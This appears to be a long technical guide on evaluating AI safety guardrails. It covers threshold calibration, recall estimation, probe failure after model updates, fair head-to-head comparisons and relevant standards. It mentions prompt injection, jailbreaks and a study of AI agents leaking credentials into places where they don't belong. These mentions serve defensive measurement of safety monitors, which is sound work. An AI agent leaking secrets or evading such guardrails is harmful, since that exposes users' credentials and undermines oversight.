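A threshold chosen on separate data can still fail if the new data are of a different kind. Xiao calibrated a threshold for DonkeyRail on 192 replies, allowing at most three false alarms, and it raised none. Xiao then applied it to 192 test replies that involved the same four tasks but used new request templates and new formats for the stored emails. Xiao ran the experiment separately for two language models, Luna and Sol, which wrote the replies.

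| | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in calibration, chosen threshold | 0/192 | 0/192 |
| False alarms in the test, chosen threshold | 15/192 (7.8%) | 69/192 (35.9%) |
| False alarms in the test, default threshold of 0.5 | 70/192 (36.5%) | 98/192 (51.0%) |
| Attacks caught, chosen threshold | 1/19 | No attacks to catch |
| Attacks caught, default threshold of 0.5 | 11/19 | No attacks to catch |

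The new threshold reduced false alarms compared with the default, but the false-positive rate was still far above the target of under 2%, and ten of the eleven detections were lost. It lost so many because many legitimate replies quote or reuse an email and therefore score higher than the attacks.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain Sol's result. Zero false alarms in 192 independent replies would give an upper bound of 2.0% on the false-positive rate, but the replies came from only 24 templates. Counting templates instead of replies gives a more cautious bound of 13.8%. Luna's 7.8% is below that bound, but Sol's 35.9% is far above it. In an earlier experiment, where the calibration and test replies shared templates, the calibrated threshold produced no false alarms in the test and caught none of 13 attacks. Xiao changed the templates and the email formats together, so it is unclear which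 caused the failure.

A random split of one dataset would have hidden this problem, because both halves would have contained the same templates. For a live service, a better check is to choose the threshold on earlier weeks of traffic and test it on a later week.

### Estimating recall from traffic

Many services already send flagged messages to human reviewers. The reviewers' decisions give the guardrail's precision but not its recall, which also depends on the harmful messages it didn't flag. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) makes the same point about search systems, where an audit has to examine the excluded items because any missed item must be among them.

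Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests in a month and its guardrail flags 5,000 of them. Reviewers label a random 500 of the flagged requests and a random 2,000 of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Reviewed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Found harmful | 300 (60%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Estimated harmful requests | 3,000 | 995 |
| Estimated safe requests | 2,000 | 994,005 |

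Estimated precision is 60%. Estimated recall is 3,000/(3,000 + 995), or about 75%, and estimated FPR is 2,000/(2,000 + 994,005), or about 0.2%.

Without the second column, recall could be almost anything. It would be 97% if the guardrail had missed 100 harmful requests and 10% if it had missed 27,000. Reviewers of flagged requests would find the same 60% precision either way. FPR would hardly change, because nearly all requests are safe in both cases. When harmful content is rare, reviewing flagged requests therefore gives precision and a good approximation of FPR.

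The recall estimate is much less certain than the other two because it depends on only two missed requests. The 95% Wilson interval for 2 in 2,000 runs from 0.027% to 0.36%, or between about 270 and 3,600 missed requests among the 995,000. With the number of harmful flags held at 3,000, recall could range from 45% to 92%. Precision's interval is 56% to 64%, and FPR's is about 0.18% to 0.22%.

Even if none of the 2,000 unflagged requests had been harmful, the upper bound on misses would still be about 1,900 requests, so recall could be as low as 61%. Reviewing 20,000 unflagged requests would give a more precise estimate. If 20 of them were harmful, estimated recall would still be 75%, but the interval would narrow to between 66% and 82%.

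Labelling errors also matter more among unflagged requests. Each harmful request found there stands for about 500 others, so if one of the two was really safe, estimated recall would rise from 75% to 86%. If reviewers had overlooked a third harmful one, it would fall to 67%. A second reviewer should check every unflagged request that the first labels harmful, and a random sample of those labelled safe.

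### Sampling more where misses are likely

If the guardrail returns a score, reviewers can concentrate on requests that fell just short of the threshold. They divide the traffic into bands by score, draw a random sample from each band and weight each result by the size of its band. The scores needn't be accurate probabilities. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the random draws and the weights make the estimate valid, and the scores only determine how the items are grouped.

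The weights can give a few labels great influence over the estimated rates. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) validates a model that searches police crash reports for pregnant people. The researcher sampled heavily where the model's probability was between 0.30 and 0.95, and drew 100 reports from above 0.95 and 25 from below 0.30. If only 15 reports had been drawn from one band, a single mislabelled report would have had a weight above 300 and could have accounted for most of the estimated false positives. The paper gives unweighted rates beside the weighted ones to show how much the weights change the result.

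Low-scoring requests still need review when traffic is split into bands. Suppose that 20,000 of the 995,000 unflagged requests in the example scored just below the threshold. Reviewers label 1,000 of those and find 40 harmful, which implies 800 misses. They also label 1,000 of the other 975,000 and find none. Estimated recall is 79%, but those 975,000 could still contain up to 3,700 harmful requests, which would put recall at 40%. This lower limit on recall is worse than before because the band with nearly all the traffic got only half as many reviews. A bootstrap would miss this uncertainty, as it does whenever a count is zero.

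Even a well-planned review may find too few harmful items. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) tested a scanner that looks for problems in records of AI agents at work. The researchers aimed to have people grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, but they struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed problems, and their intervals for recall were wide. A service in that situation can publish its precision and FPR with reasonable confidence and give recall as a range.

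### When the underlying model changes

A validated threshold can stop working after a model update. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim measured this for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. They trained each probe on one version of the model and set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they replaced the model with a newer version, left the probe and threshold unchanged, and scored the same test prompts again.

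They ran 18 such tests on 16 updates of public models, and counted the threshold as damaged if the FPR at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the first phase, the threshold was damaged in eight of nine tests, always because the FPR rose. In the second phase, it was damaged in three of nine; the FPR rose in two of those and fell in one. Most updates in the first phase turned a base model into a chat model, while most in the second replaced one chat model with another or added a further stage of training. The second phase is probably closer to how a running service would be updated. They also formatted the prompts differently in the two phases, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

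The largest rise in FPR was from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a million benign prompts, that is about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. In the one test where the FPR fell, recall also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006 in any of the 18 tests, so a team that monitored only AUROC would have missed both failures.

The counts of damaged thresholds are less certain than these examples. Shire and Kim chose the cut-off of doubling or halving after seeing some of the first scores. In four of the ten tests where the FPR at least doubled on average, the range over repeated data splits includes increases smaller than a doubling.

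To fix this, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them. This brought the average FPR to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine first-phase tests, without any new labels. It didn't always restore recall, which in the worst-hit case was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. The stored prompts also need protection, because when ten of the 1,000 were harmful prompts chosen for their high scores, the reset threshold caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

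These figures don't apply directly to text-only guardrails. Replacing the main model doesn't change their verdict on a given prompt, though it may change the responses they have to classify. An update to the guardrail itself is a closer parallel, and the provider of a hosted service may decide when that happens. In either case, running a stored set of benign messages after every update is an easy check, but detecting a fall in recall also requires labelled harmful messages.

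### Harmful requests that the main model would answer

A guardrail's recall counts every harmful request equally, including those the main model would have refused anyway. Karne measured recall separately on the requests the model answers, where a miss is most likely to lead to harm.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public datasets and prepared three versions of each, with indirect, direct and blunt wording. Karne sent each version to the main model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, eight times and counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. The model answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. Each guardrail's threshold was set to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from real chatbot users and stayed the same for all three versions. The table shows recall on the indirect requests.

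| Guardrail | All 647 | The 307 that the model refused | The 340 that the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% |

Every guardrail caught a smaller share of the requests that the model answered. Karne attributes this to the model and the guardrails both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm, so they tend to miss the same requests. The model refused the blunt version of 344 requests every time but answered them in a softer wording. For 86% of these requests, two automatic graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

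Ordinary benchmarks can hide this gap because main models refuse most of the items. Gemma answered only 60 of the 647 requests in their original wording. A guardrail that caught the other 587 and none of those 60 would still have an overall recall of 91%.

Part of the gap could arise because the requests the model answers are milder than those it refuses. Karne checked this by dividing the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. With the four guardrails pooled, recall on refused requests was 1.13 to 1.88 times recall on answered requests in every category. This makes severity a less likely explanation, although requests within a category can still differ in severity.

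The size of the gap also depends on the main model. Recall on refused indirect requests was 1.0 to 3.4 times recall on answered ones with Qwen3-32B, compared with 1.1 to 6.4 times with Gemma. A local test therefore has to use the service's own main model and system prompt, and testers should repeat it when they replace that model.

In a live service, catching a request the model would refuse can still be useful, although Karne argues that it adds nothing. The flag can help to identify a persistent attacker, and the next version of the model may not refuse the same request. Overall recall is therefore still worth reporting, alongside recall on the requests the model answered. Recall on answered requests will often rest on few items. If a guardrail caught 30 of 60 answered requests, the interval would run from 38% to 62%.

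### Records to keep

Even a careful measurement needs records that let someone check it later. Tantular Cyber combines conventional code scanners with a small language model that explains their findings. Ghifiardi and Rachman had published that 57% of these explanations cited only code the model had been shown. When they audited their files, they found they couldn't reproduce the figure. They hadn't kept the individual outputs, the run had started before the code version named in its record existed, and they had discarded the marker that shows whether the code contained unsaved changes.

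They now keep three kinds of results separate: the 57%, which remains as a historical figure; exploratory results from re-scoring the saved outputs of other runs; and a new baseline, which will come from a controlled run with full records. They won't plot the three in one series or measure improvement against the 57%.

In the other runs, a shorter prompt seemed to raise the share of well-grounded explanations from 56% (45 of 80) to 72% (52 of 72). The second denominator is smaller because the scoring rule excluded eight explanations that cited no code. Counting them as failures gives 65% (52 of 80). The researchers could separate the real change from the effect of the scoring rule only because they had saved the individual outputs.

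They also found that the software serving their models had replaced two model files during a comparison. The harness had recorded the file versions only at the start, so the original report listed the wrong versions. Their new protocol records the version before and after every request and excludes the response if the version changed.

For a guardrail test, the same lessons lead to the following records.

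| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Written policy, with its date | Checking what counted as unsafe when reviewers labelled the items |
| Sampling period, group sizes and number drawn from each group | Recomputing the weights |
| Each reviewer's label before discussion | Recomputing agreement |
| Item identifiers for the threshold set and the final test set | Checking that the two don't overlap |
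| The guardrail's full output for every item, and the exact input it received | Recounting, and scoring unreadable outputs under another rule |
| Model and code versions at the start and end, or for every request | Detecting a change during the run |
| A log of every run on the final test set | Checking that there was only one |

Privacy can limit what a service keeps, because real messages often contain personal data. *Persona Guardrail* stores identifiers and totals in its routine metrics and leaves out the text of prompts and responses. That is sensible for monitoring, but nobody can recount a result from totals alone. Karne's release is a workable compromise. It includes the labels and guardrail scores for each request, but the model's responses are available only to people who ask for them. Outsiders can recompute every rate from such a file, though they would need the text to dispute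 a label.

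## What does a head-to-head comparison require?

To show that one guardrail is better than another, testers need a head-to-head comparison, in which every guardrail judges the same items under one written protocol. Even a careful measurement of one guardrail alone can't show this. Testers should write the whole protocol before they run any guardrail on the test items.

| Step | What the testers do |
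|---|---|
| 1. Question and primary metric | Name the use, the guardrails and the one figure that will decide between them |
| 2. Items and labels | Give every guardrail the same items and score all verdicts against the same reference labels |
| 3. Format | Run each guardrail with the template and output format that its developer documents |
| 4. Tuning | Spend the same effort on each guardrail, with the same validation data |
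| 5. Settings | Report results at default settings and at a matched FPR in separate tables |
| 6. Failed outputs | Apply one rule to every output without a verdict |
| 7. Contamination | Look for test items in the training data, and report results with and without them |
| 8. Analysis | Compare the verdicts item by item and give an interval for the difference |
| 9. Release | Publish each guardrail's verdict on each item |

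### Fixing the question first

Testers who choose which scores to compare after seeing the results can change which guardrail wins. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, compares ten detectors of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text an AI system will read). On attacks hidden in emails, a detector called Sentinel had an F1 of 87% and one called PIGuard had 86%. On attacks hidden in tables, PIGuard had 91% and Sentinel had 3%. The testers favoured PIGuard because it did well on both, which is a good reason to choose it for an agent that reads emails and tables, but not for one that reads only emails.

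The written question should therefore specify the data and the main figure to compare, such as recall on harmful emails at an FPR of 1%. It should also state the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Testers can still report other figures as secondary results.

### The same items, in each guardrail's own format

Datasets with the same name can contain different items, so testers should compute a hash (a short code derived from the text) for each item and check that the hashes match across guardrails.

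If testers correct labels only on the items counted as one guardrail's errors, that guardrail's score can only go up. They should also review the labels on items it got right, and then rescore every guardrail with the corrected labels.

Each guardrail should be given the text in the prompt template it was trained with, because a single shared template would favour the guardrail whose own template it most resembled.

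Equalizing tuning effort is harder, because developers who test their own guardrail have usually spent months on it. The simplest solution is to tune none of the guardrails. Otherwise, testers should give each guardrail the same validation items and the same number of attempts at a prompt or threshold, and record every attempt. Neither approach removes the advantage of a developer whose training data resemble the test data, so at least one test set should come from people who developed none of the guardrails.

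### Default settings and matched false-positive rates

Results at default settings show how a guardrail performs when a user installs it and changes nothing. They are weaker evidence of which guardrail better distinguishes harmful items from safe ones, because developers choose different trade-offs between recall and FPR.

In Mozilla.ai's email test, PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks with an FPR of about 26%, while Sentinel caught 82% with an FPR of about 6%. The published precision and recall imply these FPRs, because the test used 11,250 attacks and 11,248 benign prompts. We can't tell from these figures whether PIGuard is the better detector or just has a lower threshold.

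A matched-FPR comparison can separate these explanations. For a target FPR of 2%, testers take safe items from outside the test set, choose a threshold for each guardrail so that it flags 2% of them, and then measure recall on the test items. Karne's comparison followed this method, setting every guardrail to flag 1% of benign prompts.

Guardrails can be matched on false-positive rate (FPR) only approximately. If a guardrail flags 20 of 1,000 safe items, the 95% interval for its FPR runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. Testers should therefore report each guardrail's FPR on the test items alongside its recall.

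When a guardrail returns a verdict without a score, testers can't adjust its threshold, but they can measure its FPR and set the other guardrails to match. A guardrail with only a few distinct scores may jump from an FPR of 1% to 6%. Testers should then report the available setting nearest the target FPR, because interpolating between the two settings would repeat the error in DonkeyRail's code.

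Matching matters less when one guardrail is better on both rates. The table shows four of the guardrails that Oblakov and colleagues tested on Russian requests disguised with misspellings and similar changes.

| Guardrail | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85% | 5% | 89% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 84% | 11% | 85% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 79% | 3% | 86% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% |

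Qwen3Guard has slightly higher recall than Nemotron and less than half its FPR, so it did better on these items whichever error matters more. HiveTraceGuard-Pro catches more unsafe requests than YuFeng-XGuard but flags about four times as many safe ones. These last two models have almost equal F1 scores, and only a matched comparison could show which one better separates safe from unsafe requests.

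Results at default settings and at a matched FPR belong in separate tables. If one table ranked both by recall, a guardrail with a default FPR of 13% could place above a better one that the testers had held to 2%.

### Failed outputs

Leaving out items without a usable verdict causes an extra problem in a comparison, because guardrails are then scored on different sets of items. On the Aegis 2.0 responses, Oblakov and colleagues dropped 36 of 852 items for one NVIDIA guardrail and 39 for another, but none for the other thirteen guardrails in their main table. They point out that dropping such items, instead of counting them as errors, can raise a guardrail's score but never lower it. Their rule therefore favours the guardrails that most often fail to give a usable verdict.

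Testers can avoid this by scoring failed outputs according to what the application would do with them, as long as they apply the same rule to every guardrail. They can also add a second result for only the items on which every guardrail gave a verdict. The second result shouldn't replace the first, because the items that make a guardrail fail may also be the hard ones.

### Looking for test items in the training data

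Oblakov and colleagues searched their training data for their test items. They split each item into short runs of words and counted how many of these runs appeared in each of 736,803 training texts. To check the method, they planted test items among the training texts. Exact copies scored 1, the maximum, and copies with a fifth of the text missing scored at least 0.70.

| Test set | Overlap with training data | HiveTraceGuard-Pro's score |
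|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injection | At least 27.1% | Recall 99.9% |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 82% |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Recall 80% |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 51% |
| English prompt injection | 0.07% | Recall 88% |

The 0.07% in the last row is misleading. The English and Russian injection sets are translations of the same 4,417 items, and a search that compares words within one language can't find an item that the guardrail was trained on in the other language. The search also misses training items disguised with swapped letters or similar changes.

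Removing the overlapping items barely changes recall on the Russian set, since HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed only four of the 4,417. But the remaining items come from a repository that also supplied training data, so they aren't a fresh test. The team also held back 156 Russian attacks until the guardrail was final, and these provide better evidence. HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 142 of them (91%), including all 22 prompt injections and 108 of 120 jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The comparison with other guardrails doesn't include this set.

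Testers can rarely search their competitors' training data, so they have to rely on what the developers disclose. Oblakov and colleagues did this for one NVIDIA guardrail and marked its Aegis 2.0 scores because its training data derive partly from that dataset. When testers find an overlap, they should remove the affected items for every guardrail and repeat the comparison. Oblakov's team rescored only their own guardrail, so they can't say how the ranking would change.

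### Comparing verdicts item by item

Suppose guardrails A and B run on the same 1,000 harmful prompts. A catches 860 and B catches 840. Many patterns of agreement between A and B would produce these totals, including the two below.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 810 | 710 |
| Only A catches | 50 | 150 |
| Only B catches | 30 | 130 |
| Neither catches | 110 | 10 |
| McNemar's test | p ≈ 0.03 | p ≈ 0.23 |
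| A's lead in recall, 95% interval | 0.3 to 3.7 points | −1.3 to 5.3 points |

McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the guardrails disagree. If A and B had equal recall, each of these prompts would be as likely to be A's catch as B's, like the toss of a fair coin. Let b be the number that only A catches and c the number that only B catches. The test statistic is:

**χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)**

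In case 1 this is 20²/80 = 5, and in case 2 it is 20²/280 = 1.43. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the two recalls were equal. A 50–30 split would be unusual in 80 coin tosses, but a 150–130 split would not be in 280. When there are few disagreements, testers should use the exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. It gives p-values of 0.03 in case 1 and 0.26 in case 2.

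The published totals are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them which one occurred. They are consistent with anything from 20 prompts that only A catches and none that only B catches (p ≈ 0.00001) to 160 that only A catches and 140 that only B catches (p ≈ 0.25). A large enough gap gives a low p-value even under the least favourable pattern, but only if both guardrails judged the same items. Borrowed figures come without item-level verdicts and often from different items, so they can't be used for a paired test.

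Comparing the two guardrails' separate intervals is a poor substitute for the paired test. The 95% interval for recall is 83.7% to 88.0% for A and 81.6% to 86.1% for B. These intervals overlap, even though the paired test gives fairly good evidence of a real difference in case 1. A test for two independent samples gives p ≈ 0.21 in both cases because it ignores the pairing.

Two runs of a guardrail can have the same overall scores but disagree on many individual cases. Mozilla.ai's testers ran FlowJudge, a language model that grades outputs against written criteria, three times on the same 13,054 tool calls by AI agents. Each run had an F1 of 0.5 and a recall of 0.52. But the kappa between any two runs was only 0.26 or 0.27, so two runs may have disagreed on as many as 37% of the calls.

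Testers need to run a separate McNemar's test on the safe items to compare the two guardrails' FPRs. Otherwise, they could report that A has significantly higher recall and miss that its FPR is also significantly higher. McNemar's test doesn't work for precision or F1, because their denominators depend on how many items each guardrail flags. For those metrics, testers can use a bootstrap, resampling whole clusters where items are related. They compute the metric for both guardrails on each resample and record the difference.

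A high p-value doesn't show that two systems are equal. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents copy passwords and access keys into places where they don't belong. The same 108 tasks were run with two sets of made-up credentials, and the agent leaked them in 25.9% of runs with one set and 20.4% with the other. The exact McNemar's test gave p = 0.15, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.8 to 12.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues correctly conclude that the data neither distinguish the two rates nor show them to be equal, since the interval includes both zero and a large difference.

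### Many guardrails, many tests

Fifteen guardrails make 105 pairs. If all fifteen were equally good, testers who treated every p-value below 0.05 as a real difference would expect about five false findings on each test set. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so a developer who compares a new guardrail with fourteen competitors would need a p-value below 0.0036. The 0.03 in case 1 would no longer be enough.

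Li and colleagues used a similar correction when they tested nine routes by which a credential can leak, such as from a web page to a local file. For each route, they compared the leak rate in risky runs with the rate in control runs. Four of the nine p-values were below 0.05, but only two were below the corrected threshold of 0.0056.

Holm's method gives the same protection against false findings but misses fewer real ones. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The third-smallest p-value in this test, calculated from the published counts, was 0.0068. That is below its threshold of 0.05/7, or 0.0071, so Holm's method would have kept three routes.

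*MCPHunt* reports uncorrected p-values for its main results, partly because the team had defined the nine routes in advance. Defining them early prevents the team from picking routes to suit the data, but running nine tests still raises the chance of a false finding. Testers can avoid a correction by naming one primary comparison in the protocol and treating the rest as exploratory.

When many guardrails are compared, some of the winner's lead is probably due to luck with the test items. Retesting the top few on new items would show how much of the lead remains.

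### Two recent comparisons against the protocol

Artificial Analysis and Oblakov et al. both ran every guardrail themselves, which makes their comparisons much better than tables of copied scores, but both leave out several steps.

| Step | Artificial Analysis with NVIDIA | Oblakov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Primary metric | Average F1 over three datasets | Geometric mean of 19 group scores |
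| Items | The same 7,232 prompts | The same items, minus failed outputs |
| Format | Developer's format, or a disclosed policy or prompt | Developer's format for prompts, one shared format for responses |
| Tuning | The same policy text across all datasets | Own guardrail developed with the help of internal test sets |
| Matched FPR | None | None |
| Failed outputs | No rule given | Left out, with counts |
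| Contamination | No check reported | Search of own training data |
| Paired analysis | None | None |
| Item-level verdicts | None released | Stored but not released |

#### Artificial Analysis with NVIDIA

Of the 7,232 prompts, 1,699 come from the WildGuard test set, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. Artificial Analysis ran the models at temperature zero and sorted them into four groups by how much text it had to supply.

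| Group | Text supplied with each test prompt | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Native | None beyond the model's own template or service | Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, OpenAI's omni-moderation, two NVIDIA models |
| Vendor template | The developer's published template | WildGuard, two more NVIDIA models |
| Own policy | A safety policy written by Artificial Analysis | gpt-oss-safeguard (two sizes), Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma |
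| Classifier prompt | A short instruction written by Artificial Analysis | gpt-oss (two sizes), a general-purpose model |

The study published every prompt in full, so readers can see where the wording might have affected a score. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard includes definitions, exceptions for harmless mentions of sensitive topics and six worked examples. ShieldGemma's policy is two sentences long and covers more kinds of harm than the four categories its developer advertises. If gpt-oss-safeguard scores higher, the difference in instructions may explain part of the gap. Comparisons within the native group don't have this problem.

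NVIDIA took part in a comparison of fifteen models, four of which it developed. Artificial Analysis says it ran the analysis independently, and the published prompts make obvious favouritism in the set-up easier to spot. Two of NVIDIA's models ran in more than one mode, which gave the company extra chances at a high score, though IBM's Granite Guardian also ran in two modes. Each model's verdict on each item would let outsiders check the scores directly.

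The headline average weights the three datasets equally, so one XSTest prompt counts for roughly as much as eleven ToxicChat prompts. If a guardrail catches 180 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts and flags 20 of its 250 safe ones, ten more false alarms would lower its F1 there from 90% to 88% and its headline average by about 0.7 points. Small differences in the ranking could therefore depend on a few prompts. The same institute produced WildGuard and the WildGuard test set, so this guardrail is more likely than the others to have been trained on test prompts, or at least on data labelled by the same conventions.

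The comparison is good evidence of large differences in how these models screen prompts at default settings, and a buyer could use it to choose which ones to test locally. It is weak evidence for ranking models with similar scores, and it doesn't cover responses, because the assistant's reply was left blank. Artificial Analysis describes the work as short of a full benchmark launch.

#### HiveTraceGuard-Pro against fourteen others

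Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guardrails and put 15 in their main table: the 11 with the highest overall scores, including their own, and four widely used ones that scored lower. All the scores come from their own runs. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranks third, although it has 0.6 billion parameters and the two guardrails above it have 2 and 8 billion.

Three of the nineteen benchmark groups use test sets that the team built. Without them, HiveTraceGuard-Pro drops from third to fifth. On all nineteen, it leads the fourth-place guardrail by only 0.7432 to 0.7420. The researchers warn against treating such a close ranking as stable, since retraining the same model with different random seeds moved one of their F1 scores by about 0.011.

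The ranking also depends heavily on one public dataset, the multilingual RTP-LX. A geometric mean penalises very low scores, and most of the leading guardrails score poorly on RTP-LX. HiveTraceGuard-Pro scores 0.326 there, compared with 0.157 for YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B and 0.108 for Qwen3Guard 8B. Without RTP-LX, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's overall score would be 0.778, behind YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B at 0.834, Qwen3Guard 8B at 0.807 and at least two others. The English-response part of RTP-LX has only 26 safe items. A protocol dated before the run would show that the testers hadn't chosen the geometric mean for its effect on the ranking.

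The results for responses have a different weakness. Every guardrail, including HiveTraceGuard-Pro, received the response without the request. This may hurt guardrails trained to judge the two together more than others.

The comparison supports some narrower claims. On ordinary Russian requests, HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed about 5% of 345 harmful prompts, and SingGuard-2B, its closest competitor there, missed about 12%. Even if the two never missed the same prompt, McNemar's test would give a p-value of at most about 0.006 after allowing for rounding. That is good evidence of higher recall if this was the one planned comparison, but the difference might not be significant after correcting for fourteen comparisons. HiveTraceGuard-Pro also had a higher FPR, at about 2% compared with 1%, so SingGuard might close some of the gap with a lower threshold. The team had also used this test set during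 development.

The 99.9% recall on Russian prompt injection is much weaker evidence, because at least 27.1% of the items overlap with the training data and the set contains no safe items. The paper gives no intervals for differences between guardrails, and no third party has reproduced the comparison. Anyone can download HiveTraceGuard-Pro and test it on the public datasets, but the internal test sets and the evaluation code are not public.

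### When the pairs do not match

A paired test can give a very low p-value even when the comparison isn't fair. Li and colleagues tested a guard that tracks the secrets an agent has read and stops it from writing them elsewhere. They compared 387 pairs of runs, each with one unguarded run and one guarded run. The share of runs that leaked a secret was 40.1% without the guard and 4.7% with it. In 139 pairs only the unguarded run leaked, and in 2 pairs only the guarded run did.

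The pairs had the same task names, but 345 of the 387 had different prompt text. The team collected the unguarded runs in April 2026 and the guarded runs in July, using different versions of the code. McNemar's test on these counts leaves little doubt that the two sets of runs differ, but it can't show how much of the difference the guard caused.

The submitted paper also wrongly described the experiment as a simulation on saved runs from five models, and claimed that the guard cut unsafe writes to zero for four of them. Li and colleagues have withdrawn these claims because the evidence came from live runs of a single model and they could find nothing in their files that reproduced the other figures.

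They then ran a smaller comparison of 39 pairs with identical prompts on the same day, all on tasks in which the agent reads web pages. Leaks fell from 79.5% to 51.3% with the guard on. Only the unguarded run leaked in 12 pairs, and only the guarded run leaked in one, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.003. This is better evidence that the guard works, though the two sets of runs still used different code versions. In the earlier comparison, 46% of guarded runs on web tasks leaked, which is close to the new 51%. The other eight kinds of task, where the first comparison found no leaks with the guard on, were not retested.

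Guardrail testers can prevent this kind of mismatch by comparing the hash of each input before computing any results, and stopping if any hash differs. They should also alternate between guardrails as they work through the items, especially with hosted services, so that an update halfway through doesn't affect only one of them.

### Competitors that testers set up badly

Testers who rerun a competing system may run it badly, usually by accident. In *Benchmarking Crimes* (2018), van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues audited 50 papers on software defences from leading computer-security conferences in 2010 and 2015. They found improper comparisons in 16. The most common fault, in 12 papers, was the lack of a proper baseline, such as the same software without the defence.

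Only 15 of the 50 papers compared their system with others, and four of those did so unfairly. Two reported much slower results for competitors than the competitors' own papers had, without explaining why. One used a competitor's unoptimised result although the original paper also had an optimised one, and one ran a competitor with settings that seemed unsuitable. Each error made the paper's own system look better than it was, but the auditors found no evidence of deliberate cheating.

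Two people read every paper and disagreed about some detail in eight of the 50, so the classification seems fairly reliable. The figures are still a rough guide to guardrail research, because the papers are old, most of the comparisons concern speed, and the 95% interval for 4 in 15 is 11% to 52%.

Guardrail testers can check each rerun against the developer's published score, just as they would check a harness. They should decide beforehand how large a gap will trigger an investigation, and report what they find. They should investigate surprisingly high scores for their own guardrail just as thoroughly.

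Reading a few dozen raw outputs before the full run catches many faults. When Mozilla.ai's testers added worked examples to the prompt for a grading model called GLIDER, it graded the examples instead of the tool call. They noticed this and tested GLIDER without the examples. If they had looked only at the scores, they might have blamed the model for a problem with the prompt.

Testers should also check that a guardrail is meant for the task. Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guardrails, including several built only to detect prompt injection. Most of these prompt-injection detectors have overall scores close to zero because the suite mainly tests for harmful content. They aren't in the main table, but the paper's medians for the field include them, which can make any general-purpose guardrail look better by comparison. The researchers acknowledge that an unexpectedly low score may come from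 how they set up a competitor's guardrail, so they compare model sizes mainly within the same family.

The developers of a competing guardrail are best placed to spot mistakes in its configuration. Before the final run, testers can send them the exact prompt, the settings and a sample of outputs, with a deadline for reply. The testers can then publish any objections they reject. The developers shouldn't see the test items, because they could tune the guardrail to those items.

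Publishing the item-level verdicts lets others check the comparison. The file needs the same item-level records as a local test, for every guardrail, plus the hash of each item. A developer who suspects a fault can then look for the items that went wrong, and readers can run McNemar's test on any pair of guardrails. A later team could also test a new guardrail on the same items and compare its verdicts with the stored ones, without rerunning the older guardrails.

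## Which published standards apply, and what do they leave open?

As of early October 2026, no standards body appears to have published a standard for guardrail metrics. Testers can draw on general machine learning standards and on checklists from diagnostic medicine, where researchers have reported the same metrics for decades.

Some guardrail projects use the word "standard" more loosely. *CircleGuardBench* is subtitled "New Standard for Evaluating AI Moderation Models", but it is one team's benchmark of detection, jailbreak resistance, false positives and speed. For datasets with only safe or only harmful items, HiveTrace's public leaderboard reports only the rates that can be calculated from them. However, it gives every dataset equal weight when averaging FPR, regardless of how hard its safe items are.

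Governments have not addressed this subject so far. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, published guidance for third-party testers in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) excludes safeguard testing, even automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

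### The ISO/IEC specification for classifiers

The closest formal document is ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022). It covers machine-learning classifiers in general, so it applies to most guardrails, and it defines recall, precision and false-positive rate in the usual way.

It requires that all the models in a comparison be tested on the same data, and that the test data not overlap with the training data. A table that mixes copied and measured scores meets the first requirement only if the authors can show that both sets of scores come from the same test items. Zaratiana and colleagues' table contains no evidence of this.

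The second requirement is harder to meet, because testers can rarely see a competitor's training data. ISO/IEC allows comparisons between models trained on different data if testers attribute any difference in performance to the combination of algorithm and training data. If one guardrail outperforms another, the test may support buying that guardrail, but it doesn't show that the guardrail's algorithm is better.

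Another rule forbids using test data to adjust hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model learns. A guardrail's threshold isn't strictly a hyperparameter, but the same reasoning applies.

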